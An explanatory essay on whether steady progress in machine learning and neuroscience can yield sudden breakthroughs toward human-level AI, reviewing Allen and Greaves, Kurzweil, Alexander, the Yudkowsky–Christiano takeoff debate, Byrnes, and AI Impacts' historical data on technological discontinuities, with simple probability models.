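# Can steady progress in machine learning and neuroscience produce sudden scientific breakthroughs?

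## The argument that steady progress does not guarantee breakthroughs

Forecasters of human-level artificial intelligence and their critics have long disagreed about whether steady progress in machine learning and neuroscience can lead to sudden scientific breakthroughs. Human-level AI means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Forecasters who expect it soon usually extend trends, such as cheaper computers, higher AI test scores and more detailed brain scans, until they reach the human level. Critics answer that these trends only measure improvement in what researchers already know how to do, and that human-level AI also needs ideas nobody has had yet.

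In this dispute, *incremental progress* means improvement in small steps within an established line of work. A *breakthrough* is a discovery or invention that makes possible results that refining existing methods was not producing.

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. Most of it now uses neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine how strongly each unit affects the next. Training is the process of setting these parameters. A program compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many millions of times. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network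 trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, data or parameters with broadly the same method.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Neuroscientists have complete connectomes for a few small animals, including the fruit fly. A brain emulation would be a computer model that uses the measured structure of a particular brain to reproduce its activity.

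### Allen and Greaves's case

The best-known version of the critics' argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011), published in *MIT Technology Review* that October. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain-research institute in Seattle, wrote it with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in response to the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had forecast a "singularity" for 2045, when ever smarter machines, improving ever faster, would surpass all human capabilities. Allen and Greaves accepted that this might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time.

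Allen and Greaves conceded that computing power had grown exponentially for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, and might keep growing. But a faster computer only runs its software faster, and nobody had software that thinks as people do. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, laid out the rest of their argument premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). There are three ways to get such software: understand the brain scientifically and use that understanding as a design, copy a brain without fully understanding it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

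Allen and Greaves argued against the first route by pointing to the history of neuroscience, where big discoveries had come irregularly. They cited long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use), the organisation of the cortex into columns, and neuroplasticity (the brain's capacity to rewire itself). Such findings sometimes force a field to reconsider questions it had thought settled. Allen and Greaves wrote that every so often a new paradigm, meaning a new set of shared methods and assumptions, sweeps through a science.

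They argued that measuring a brain's structure is not enough to copy it, and compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight, an analogy that Ayesha and Parag Khanna picked out in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. A programmer cannot simulate flight from a complete diagram of bird anatomy, because the diagram leaves out how the parts work together. Similarly, a wiring map of a brain leaves out what each kind of neuron does with its inputs, which one must know to build a running model. According to AI Impacts' restatement of the premise, scientists in 2011 had little of that knowledge and were not gaining it exponentially.

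On building AI from scratch, Allen and Greaves argued that the programs of the day were brittle. A chess program could beat a grandmaster but do nothing else. They saw no exponential improvement in AI research and no reason to expect any. This part of the essay has held up worst, because large language models came from this approach, and a single model can translate, summarise and write code. That does not settle whether the approach will reach human-level intelligence.

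### The complexity brake

So far the argument makes the arrival of human-level AI uncertain. Allen and Greaves argue that it will also be late because of what they call the complexity brake, which means that understanding gets harder to extend the further it goes. Each deeper level of a natural system demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, reproduces their central passage, which contrasts the brain with a computer. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas in the brain, they wrote, evolution and environment have refined every structure and circuit individually, and closer inspection keeps revealing more variation.

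Christof Koch, then chief science officer at Allen's institute, estimated that working through the possible interactions among neurons in the visual cortex would take on the order of 10 million years, assuming computers improve at the pace of Moore's law. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explains the estimate in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. Koch took 2 million neurons for the visual cortex and counted the ways in which the parts of a system can group together using the Bell number, $B_n$, which is the number of ways to divide *n* distinct things into groups. The Bell number grows quickly, from 5 for three things to 115,975 for ten.

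That figure assumes a naive approach in which scientists check every possible grouping. Koch also suggested a way to avoid this. Engineers understand a circuit by treating clusters of components as modules and then studying only how the modules interact. Splitting just ten components into two modules of five reduces the count from 115,975 to 106 (52 groupings inside each module, plus 2 for the pair). How much the brake slows research therefore depends on whether the brain divides into modules that scientists can identify. Jogalekar thought it probably does, but doubted that anyone could soon say where the boundaries lie, since the interactions change over time and the modules may change with them.

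There is a more general doubt about the brake. Arnold Kling, an economist, extended the idea to cancer and to macroeconomics, and one of his readers objected that now and then an advance reverses the trend: the world was hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Another reader replied that Newton had uncovered complexity which nobody knew was there. Both seem right. Newton's laws replaced a mass of separate rules about planets and falling bodies with a few equations, and they also opened problems that physicists are still working on. For someone who wants to build a thing, the first effect counts for more. A builder needs enough theory to make the machine work and can leave the rest of the subject open. (Whether research does get harder in general is something economists have tried to measure.)

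The complexity brake also affects the three routes unequally. Nearly all of Allen and Greaves's evidence for it concerns brains, which are full of evolved, idiosyncratic detail. An engineer who builds an AI from scratch doesn't have to reproduce that detail. Allen and Greaves claim that the brake applies to this route too, but they give little evidence for it.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) replied in the same magazine the following week with *Kurzweil Responds*. He complained that Allen appeared not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title the essay played on. Kurzweil said he had written the book specifically to answer objections like the claims that Moore's law will end, software is stuck and the brain is too complicated.

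Kurzweil agreed with his critics that discovery is irregular but denied that it mattered. He compared technology to a gas: nobody can predict where a single molecule will go, but the gas as a whole obeys precise laws of pressure and temperature because these average over a vast number of molecules. Similarly, he argued, any one project may fail or surprise everyone, but the combined result of thousands of competing projects, measured for instance as computation per dollar, follows a smooth exponential curve, which he traced back to the 1890 American census. In his account, when one paradigm runs out, as vacuum tubes did, engineers look harder for the next one and find it.

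The analogy depends on the obstacles to human-level AI being many and small, with several ways around each, rather than few and large. Allen and Greaves would dispute that condition. When *N* independent contributions of similar size add up to a total, the total's random variation, relative to its size, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With a hundred projects, that relative variation is a tenth of a single project's. Computation per dollar is plausibly such a total, because a better chip design and a cheaper manufacturing step each lower the price a little. But if progress depends on one missing idea, such as a theory of cognition, then *N* is one and no averaging takes place.

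Kurzweil's second reply concerned software. He cited a report to the US president by a council of science advisers, which included an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel about linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003, making it roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. The algorithms doubled in speed about once a year, while the hardware took a year and a half for each doubling. AI researchers call such improvement in algorithms algorithmic progress, meaning that better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

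The linear programming example refutes the idea that software always improves more slowly than hardware, but it does less to answer the critics' main point. Linear programming was the same well-defined problem in 2003 as in 1988. Everyone knew what counted as a solution, and the old algorithms would have found it eventually. Allen and Greaves were worried about software that nobody knew how to write, even in a slow version.

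Kurzweil's last reply was that a designer can borrow the brain's principles without copying each circuit. He thought it impossible that every circuit has its own design, because the genome, which carries the instructions for building a brain, comes to only about 50 million bytes after compression. Trillions of connections must therefore arise from a much smaller set of patterns, repeated many times and then adjusted by learning. The estimate limits only how much design the genome holds, and Allen and Greaves had said that the environment also shapes circuits. But a learning machine could acquire the detail that comes from experience for itself, so Kurzweil's argument holds up fairly well against this objection. It doesn't establish how hard the small set of patterns is to find.

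Lincoln Cannon, a writer sympathetic to Kurzweil's forecast, went further than Kurzweil in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011). He argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so it is a mistake to demand a theory of cognition. Kurzweil denied ever having proposed to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information, and he accepted that one must learn how the types of neuron work and how the functional modules connect. The bird analogy applies directly to Cannon's argument, while Kurzweil's mostly avoids it by conceding that some neuroscience has to come first.

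### Three claims

Allen and Greaves ran together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- The *necessity claim*: human-level AI needs breakthroughs that nobody has yet made.
- The *insufficiency claim*: steady progress in machine learning and neuroscience does not guarantee those breakthroughs.
- The *delay claim*: human-level AI is therefore far off.

The necessity claim can be true while the delay claim is false, since somebody may make the required breakthrough soon. The reverse is also possible. Present methods might suffice if engineers scaled them up far enough, but the expense might delay human-level AI until 2100 even though it requires no new idea. If the necessity claim is false, the insufficiency claim may still be true, but it no longer matters to the forecast. If breakthroughs are necessary but steady work reliably produces them, the necessity claim is true, the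 insufficiency claim is false, and extending the trend is a reasonable way to forecast. This last combination is roughly Kurzweil's view. He uses his gas analogy to attack the insufficiency claim while granting that new paradigms are needed. His linear-programming figures concern the delay claim's premise that software improves slowly. He uses his point about the brain's principles to dispute the necessity claim, or at least narrow it, and Cannon rejects that claim outright as far as a theory of the brain is concerned.

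Of the three, the insufficiency claim is the easiest to defend, because a single field that improved for decades without a breakthrough would establish it. Forecasters need to know how *often* steady work leads to a breakthrough, and the evidence on that question gives the critics less support. Gravem, Bachhuber and colleagues (2017), in *Transformative research is not easily predicted*, interviewed and surveyed 78 ecologists who had done transformative research. Most of that research had begun with incremental goals, and the scientists recognised its potential only later. Most respondents also thought transformative research was unpredictable. Because the sample includes only people who succeeded, it cannot show what share of incremental projects become transformative, but it is evidence against treating incremental work and breakthroughs as rival activities.

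The claim about delay does not follow, because a discovery can be unpredictable and still come soon. Suppose that a discovery has the same chance of coming each year, given that it has not come yet, and that the average wait is 50 years (an arbitrary figure). The chance that it comes within *t* years is then $1 - e^{-t/50}$, which is 18% for ten years and 33% for twenty. There is also a 14% chance that it takes more than a century. Even someone who believes in the 50-year average should therefore take seriously the possibility of a discovery in the next decade.

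If human-level AI needs three successive breakthroughs, with the same average of 50 years for the whole series, the chance of having all three within ten years drops to about 2%. Having alternative routes shortens the expected wait. With three independent routes, each with an average wait of 50 years, the average wait for the first success is under 17 years. Allen and Greaves could reply that the routes are not independent because the complexity brake slows them all. But their claim of delay would then depend almost entirely on the brake, and they did not measure its strength. AI Impacts similarly objects that knowing progress is slow and has far to go is not enough to tell whether it will reach a given point by a given date.

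Uncertainty about breakthroughs is enough to support the modest claim that nobody is entitled to much confidence in 2045 as the date of the singularity. Allen and Greaves ended with a bolder claim, predicting that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. To support that prediction, they need evidence about the rate of progress.

### Three senses of "sudden"

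Part of the quarrel comes from the word "sudden", which people use for at least three different things.

A breakthrough can mean a *discontinuity*, which is a jump in a measured trend, sized by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system adds 50 points at once, that is a five-year discontinuity. The size depends on which measure one picks and how one draws the earlier trend. An example in AI is an emergent ability, which is absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones on a given measure.

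A breakthrough can also mean the arrival of a new concept. Neuroplasticity changed what neuroscientists believed about the adult brain, but no measure of progress in brain research had to rise suddenly when they accepted it. A new concept may even look worse than the old method for years while people learn to use it.

"Sudden" can also mean surprising to observers, and Kurzweil built much of his case on this meaning. His 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which Allen and Greaves cited, argued that most long-range forecasters take an "intuitive linear" view of progress and so underestimate exponential trends, which are too flat to notice in their early stages. For example, a technology that starts at 1% of some target and doubles every year will reach the target in under seven years, covering half the distance in the last year. Anyone who made a linear forecast in year three would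 be surprised, even though progress never jumped and nobody had a new idea.

Allen and Greaves were writing about concepts, but Kurzweil mostly answered with measures such as computation per dollar. That measure can rise smoothly even when the insights behind it come irregularly, as his own account of the vacuum tube and its successors requires. For the same reason, no one can use its smooth rise to predict when a field will get the one insight it needs to progress.

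## Theories of how gradual change can produce a sudden result

Small improvements can add up unnoticed until they produce a sudden breakthrough. Theorists have described several ways this can happen. A technology may improve for years before it is good enough to use, an invention may lack one essential part, or a growing stock of ideas may offer more and more combinations to try. Each explanation rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

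### Thresholds

Suppose an old technology scores 100 on some measure and improves by 5% a year, while a new one scores only 20 but improves by 20% a year. Nobody can use the new technology until year 15, perhaps because it is unreliable or doesn't fit existing equipment. By then the old technology has reached about 208 and the new one about 308, so the best score available to users jumps from 208 to 308. The old technology would have needed about eight more years to get that far, so this is an eight-year discontinuity, even though both technologies improved at a constant rate.

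The jump comes entirely from the delay. The new technology overtakes the old one in year 12, and if people could use it by then they would switch, so the record would start to climb by 20% a year instead of 5% without any jump. Each year of delay after the crossing adds about 2.7 years to the discontinuity. If the new technology became usable only in year 20, the discontinuity would be nearly 22 years. In general, if the technologies grow at rates $g_{old}$ and $g_{new}$ and cross at time $t^*$, and the new one becomes usable at a later time $t$, the size of the discontinuity in years is

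$$D = (t - t^*)\,\frac{\ln(1+g_{new}) - \ln(1+g_{old})}{\ln(1+g_{old})}$$

For this to happen, somebody has to keep paying for the new technology during the years before it is useful for the main purpose. The jump appears only in the record of the best *usable* technology, so a discontinuity caused by a threshold can be predictable to anyone who tracks the new technology separately. In year 10, they would have seen it at 124, against 163 for the old one, and could have predicted the crossing two years ahead.

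There is also an economic objection. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews the arguments for a jump near AGI (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI). One of its examples is a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. If today's guns fire at only 100 metres a second, a manufacturer will be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to cross that threshold early. Buyers then get a far better gun at a far higher price, so bullet speed jumps but value for money hardly does. The discontinuity is therefore in the technical measure rather than the economic one. The argument assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is, since otherwise they would have no reason to pay extra to reach it.

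People can also use a half-ready technology alongside the old one, which spreads the change over time. Drivers already let computers choose the route in cars they steer themselves, so self-driving cars will not suddenly improve navigation. AI Impacts concedes that this doesn't work for every ability. For example, a human driver can't use the fast reactions of a computer that drives badly.

A process that feeds on its own output can also have a threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), two AI safety researchers, debated in writing how suddenly powerful AI will arrive, and Yudkowsky gave the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases *k* further neutrons on average, one neutron becomes $k^n$ neutrons after *n* rounds. A 0.2% increase in *k* can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. After 10,000 rounds, about one neutron in 22,000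 is left if *k* = 0.999, but there are about 22,000 for every starting neutron if *k* = 1.001.

Just above the threshold, however, the reaction grows by only 0.1% a round. The growth looks sudden because each round takes a tiny fraction of a second. If AI systems that speed up AI research create a similar loop, the loop's pace will depend on how long each round of research takes.

### Missing parts

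Some inventions need many parts and do nothing until the last one is in place. If a machine needs twenty parts and engineers finish one a year, their progress is steady, but the machine's performance stays at zero for nineteen years and then jumps. Yudkowsky used this idea against people who expect AI to improve smoothly. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later system need not have 95% of that system's intelligence.

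Suppose instead that engineers work on all twenty parts at once, and each part has the same chance of success every year, with an average wait of ten years. On average, nineteen parts are ready after 26 years and the last after 36. For the ten years in between, the field has 95% of the parts but no working result, and an outsider would probably think it had stagnated. Nobody could tell from the count of finished parts whether the last one was a month or thirty years away.

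All this assumes that a missing part has no substitute. Engineers usually have a workaround, and its quality determines whether performance jumps when the real part arrives. If every workaround is 80% as good as the real part and the losses multiply, a machine made entirely of workarounds has about 1% of full performance. Each real part then improves performance by a quarter, producing a smooth exponential curve. But if the workaround for the last part is only 1% as good, replacing it with the real part raises performance a hundredfold.

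### Combinations of ideas

New ideas often combine old ones. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this fact in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). Ten ideas can form 45 pairs, a hundred can form 4,950, and a thousand can form nearly half a million. In general, *n* ideas can form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Suppose that one pair of ideas in a hundred yields a useful new idea. In a field with 50 ideas, a new idea can pair with 50 others, so it leads on average to half a further idea, and the chain soon dies out. In a field with 200 ideas, a new idea leads on average to two more, and each of those leads to at least two again. The field passes a threshold at 100 ideas, much as the chain reaction does at *k* = 1, even though people have become no better at having ideas.

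Ideas from separate fields can combine as well. If machine learning and neuroscience have a hundred ideas each, there are 9,900 pairs of ideas from the same field and another 10,000 with one idea from each. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that steady progress in both fields could lead to something neither would have produced alone.

But researchers still have to test the pairs, and if they can test only 1,000 a year, they will find about ten useful ones whether there are 5,000 or 5 million to try. Similarly, in Weitzman's model, growth keeps accelerating only as long as people can afford to develop all the promising combinations. In the long run, the cost of developing ideas limits growth to a steady rate. The success rate may also fall over time, because researchers try the most promising pairs first.

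### Random arrivals

None of these mechanisms gives a date. The simplest model that does is the one behind the earlier example of a discovery with an average wait of 50 years, in which breakthroughs arrive at random, like calls to a telephone exchange. At an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

$$1 - e^{-rT}$$

If breakthroughs occur at random at a constant average rate of one every ten years (*r* = 0.1), there is a 14% chance of none in twenty years and a 26% chance of two or more in ten years. Steady effort can therefore produce both long gaps and sudden clusters, and neither shows that the research has changed.

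Incremental progress can raise *r* in this model, because better instruments, faster computers and more trained people each give researchers more chances to find something. If *r* doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years rises from 63% to 86%. The chance never reaches 100%, however large *r* is, so the insufficiency claim is always true in this model, even for a field where a breakthrough within a decade is almost certain.

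The model's main weakness is that it assumes *r*, the rate at which AI researchers find new paradigms, is known. Nobody knows this rate, and there are too few past cases to estimate it well.

### Alexander's estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to make a forecast without knowing the rate. He was replying to people who say that large language models (LLMs) can never reach human-level AI and that the danger is therefore remote. He accepted their premise about LLMs for the sake of argument, but disputed that it makes the danger remote.

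Alexander relied on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last from now on. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's LLMs, was nine years old in 2026. By this rule there is an even chance that another paradigm of the same importance will arrive within nine years, and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. In general, if the last paradigm arrived *T* years ago, the chance of a new one within *x* years is

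$$\frac{x}{T+x}$$

This follows from assuming that today is a random moment between the last paradigm and the next, so the share of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the last paradigm arrived $T$ years ago, the next arrives within $x$ years when that share is at least $T/(T+x)$, which has probability $x/(T+x)$.

The random-arrival model gives the same answer if one averages over all possible rates, treating each order of magnitude of *r* as equally likely beforehand, and then takes account of one arrival followed by *T* years without another:

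$$\int_0^\infty \left(1-e^{-rx}\right)\,T e^{-rT}\,dr = \frac{x}{T+x}$$

So Alexander's rule is the random-arrival model with almost nothing known about the rate. Because the rate is so uncertain, the formula also gives a 10% chance that the next paradigm takes more than 81 years.

The result depends heavily on which landmark one counts from. Alexander listed several on the road to modern LLMs, and the same formula gives very different forecasts for them:

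| Landmark | Years before 2026 | 25% chance of an equal advance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

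Alexander chooses the middle rows because well-known sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually say that the field went wrong with LLMs, so he thinks they are asking for an advance of about that size. Someone who thinks that neural networks themselves were the mistake would have to use a much older landmark and would estimate a much longer wait.

Another problem is that the list contains only ideas that led to LLMs. The formula estimates the wait for any paradigm as important as the transformer, but the necessity claim is about the specific paradigm that human-level AI needs. If we arbitrarily assume that each new paradigm has a one-in-three chance of being the right one, the chance of getting it within three years falls from 25% to 10%.

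Each row also relies on a single gap. To use more of the list, we can count *k* arrivals in *T* years, and the formula becomes $1 - (T/(T+x))^k$. Alexander's list has three landmarks in the 16 years after 2010, including the chatbots of 2022, which gives a 40% chance of another within three years. It has five in the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks, which gives 19%. These figures treat all the landmarks as equally important, which they surely aren't. But they fall on either side of his 25% for a three-year forecast, so his figure doesn't depend entirely on choosing 2017.

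Critics could also object that researchers find the easy ideas first, which would make the next paradigm harder to find than the last. Alexander replied that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out. AI has grown faster than almost any other science, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the formula suggests. If the number of researchers doubles every three years, the next three years will contain more research than the previous nine. Measuring time by research done instead of years raises the chance of a new paradigm within three years from 25% to 53%. But if ideas become harder to find at the same pace, the chance falls back to 25%. The argument therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find, and Alexander gives no data on this.

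He also wrote that AI companies will not risk money on new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling ever stalls, they will spend a few months trying out proposals that "they already have lying around", and progress will resume at its old pace. This fits poorly with his first argument, because if companies hardly look for new paradigms now, the past rate of discovery may be a poor guide to the next few years. The idea needed for human-level AI may also not be among those proposals.

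Even with these problems, Alexander's estimate seriously weakens the claim that human-level AI is many decades away because it needs one more idea as big as the transformer. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why the next such idea should take so much longer than the last few did. The estimate is much less useful for predicting when that idea will arrive.

### The case for continuity

Even if a new paradigm arrives, the world may get some warning. AI researchers call the passage from roughly human ability to far beyond it "takeoff", and they have argued for years about whether it will involve a jump. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 and that Christiano later took over Hanson's gradualist side.

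Christiano set out his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in their 2021 exchange. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that one will already have changed the world almost as much. He expected developers to accept high costs or slow speeds to get a very useful ability early, so it would first appear in a weak and expensive form. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

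Christiano expects the total output of an old technology and a new one to grow faster, but not to jump, when the new one overtakes the old. This is like the worked example above, but without the delay. He granted that people can improve neglected things quickly, which could explain a sudden advance when a large company enters a field where only small teams had worked. But he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it became very powerful, leaving few easy improvements.

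Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change in brain design must have opened up a huge range of abilities, because chimpanzees' brains are very similar to ours, yet they don't have even a tenth of our technology. Christiano's explanation is that evolution never selected chimpanzees for building technology, whereas AI developers will aim directly at usefulness and notice partial successes. AI Impacts adds that people may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share what they learn.

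Yudkowsky seems right that evolution shows such a design change is possible. But AI developers might still reach it gradually, because they can test many versions that evolution had no reason to keep. Christiano's argument depends on useful intermediate versions existing, but it includes no direct evidence that they do.

Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker. He wrote that no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and that no forerunner of Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Market value and transaction counts exaggerate the gap between first and second place, because customers and users flock to whichever service is ahead. They are poor measures of how well the runner-up worked.

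By 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in which a technology jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at its earlier rate, so it considered such a jump unlikely by default. It found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not "decisively so". One argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would bring enormous progress in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things before, and jumps are still rare.

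The count leaves out measures that go from zero to a positive number, such as the number of scooters on the day someone makes the first one. This omission matters because an invention with a missing part stays at zero until it works. AI Impacts answers that a new machine that does something important should also improve some broader measure on which people were already making progress, such as profit, and the jump would appear there. This is a good answer for most inventions, but it is less convincing for something that stays in the laboratory until it is already very powerful.

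### Byrnes's case for a jump

That last possibility worries Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. He expects researchers eventually to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a largely uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units. Like Kurzweil, he points to the small size of the genome, and he adds that the same brain design can learn anything from farming to rocket science. In his view, LLM developers are using huge amounts of computation and engineering to compensate for the missing algorithm.

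Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has such an algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of evolved mechanisms with the view that one general learning algorithm accounts for most of what it does. The second view goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Allen and Greaves describe a brain full of individually refined circuits, which is much closer to the first view. In an appendix to *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen warns against ruling out a simple explanation just because the brain looks complicated, since natural selection is a simple explanation for the great diversity of living things. His warning is fair, but it only leaves open the possibility of a simple algorithm, which may still be hard to find. Byrnes himself says that dozens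 of theories of the cortex contradict one another and that their simulations are toys.

If someone finds the algorithm, Byrnes expects very little time between the first impressive results and superintelligence. He guesses it will take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human text. He expects a brain-like system to work out its own knowledge, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so most of the difficulty comes before the system can do anything remarkable. It also has to compete with LLMs, and few people will pay attention until it can do something LLMs can't. In the threshold example, the better the old technology is, the longer the new one goes unnoticed. By itself, though, a better old technology makes the jump smaller, because users switch from a higher starting point. Byrnes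 predicts a large jump only because he expects the new system to improve extremely fast once it works.

He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which people could arguably have invented much earlier. He also points to the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem that might have an elegant solution but remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. These examples show that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but they don't show that such an idea would reach its full power within two years.

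A commenter on Byrnes's essay disputed this last step. The commenter wrote that the core of an LLM could be explained in about 30 pages, yet getting from the basic idea to current systems took years of research. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be inefficient, the commenter argued, so researchers would first get one working on a huge computer cluster, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a single gaming chip. Researchers could also combine the algorithm with LLMs. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled human level to far above the best players takes 30 to 300 times more computation, so AlphaZero may be a poor precedent for a sudden jump.

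Recent AI progress is a better example of small changes adding up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithms improve by about a factor of three a year, and attributes most of this to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Byrnes replied in a July 2026 addition to his essay that this long series of improvements comes from LLMs' dependence on data and computation, and that a brain-like system would not need such a series. Like Kurzweil's linear-programming figures, the estimate covers only what existing systems can already do.

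Byrnes replies that gradualists must name a bottleneck that would keep a new system from reaching superintelligence for years but still allow it to be impressive. The reader suggested the slow work of making an inefficient algorithm as efficient as the brain. Byrnes thinks this work will go quickly, because neuroscientists have already described the brain in great detail and AI researchers could use its methods as soon as they understood the main idea.

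Partial versions of the algorithm would help settle the matter. If researchers discover part of what the cortex does and it immediately improves LLMs, the rest will probably arrive gradually too. If partial versions remain as useless as the simulations Byrnes describes, forecasters will have no trend to extend, and a lack of visible progress will not be evidence that the breakthrough is far off.

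## Case histories of sudden jumps in technology

Both sides of the takeoff debate appeal to the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo collected historical records and measured the jumps in them. They had verified about five jumps by 2018. By the time they finished in 2020, they had examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found ten events that each brought, at once, more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

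### Measuring a jump

The researchers looked for jumps on purpose. They gathered about ninety suggestions from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from image searches for graphs with an abrupt rise. They also offered rewards, which Discover put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they then chose measures for which they could find data and which somebody might plausibly care about. (They ruled out the number of live fish in Times Square.)

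For each new record, the researchers estimated what people would have expected from the trend up to that point. They usually treated the trend as a straight line or an exponential curve, judged by eye how long it had held, and used the average rate of progress over that period. They didn't change the expected rate after a single jump, but after two in a row they accepted that progress had become faster and began measuring against a new trend.

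Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. Five years have actually passed, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. In general, if a record gains $\Delta$ units in *t* years and had been gaining *r* units a year before, the size of the discontinuity is

$$D = \frac{\Delta}{r} - t$$

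For an exponential trend that had been growing by a fraction *g* each year, a record that multiplies by *m* gives

$$D = \frac{\ln m}{\ln(1+g)} - t$$

Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth in a day counts as having no discontinuity.

The researchers called a jump *large* if it was at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend. They called it *robust* if, in their judgement, that trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside any reasonable continuation of it. Most of the jumps they measured were not robust. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788, for example, seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but the early records are so poor that the jumps may only reflect gaps in the data.

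### Ten large jumps

These ten events passed both tests:

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
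| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| R-7 intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

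Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, so someone who follows a hundred similar trends for ten years should expect to see about one. These jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in the average trend, and 38% in trends that had at least one. The yearly rate is hard to interpret because it mixes ancient records with modern ones. Most of the jumps of every kind came after 1800, perhaps because technology sped up or only because the data are better.

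The 32% figure covers trends that people already suspected of jumping, and paying for examples of abrupt progress makes jumps overrepresented in the sample. The share is probably lower among ordinary trends, so AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

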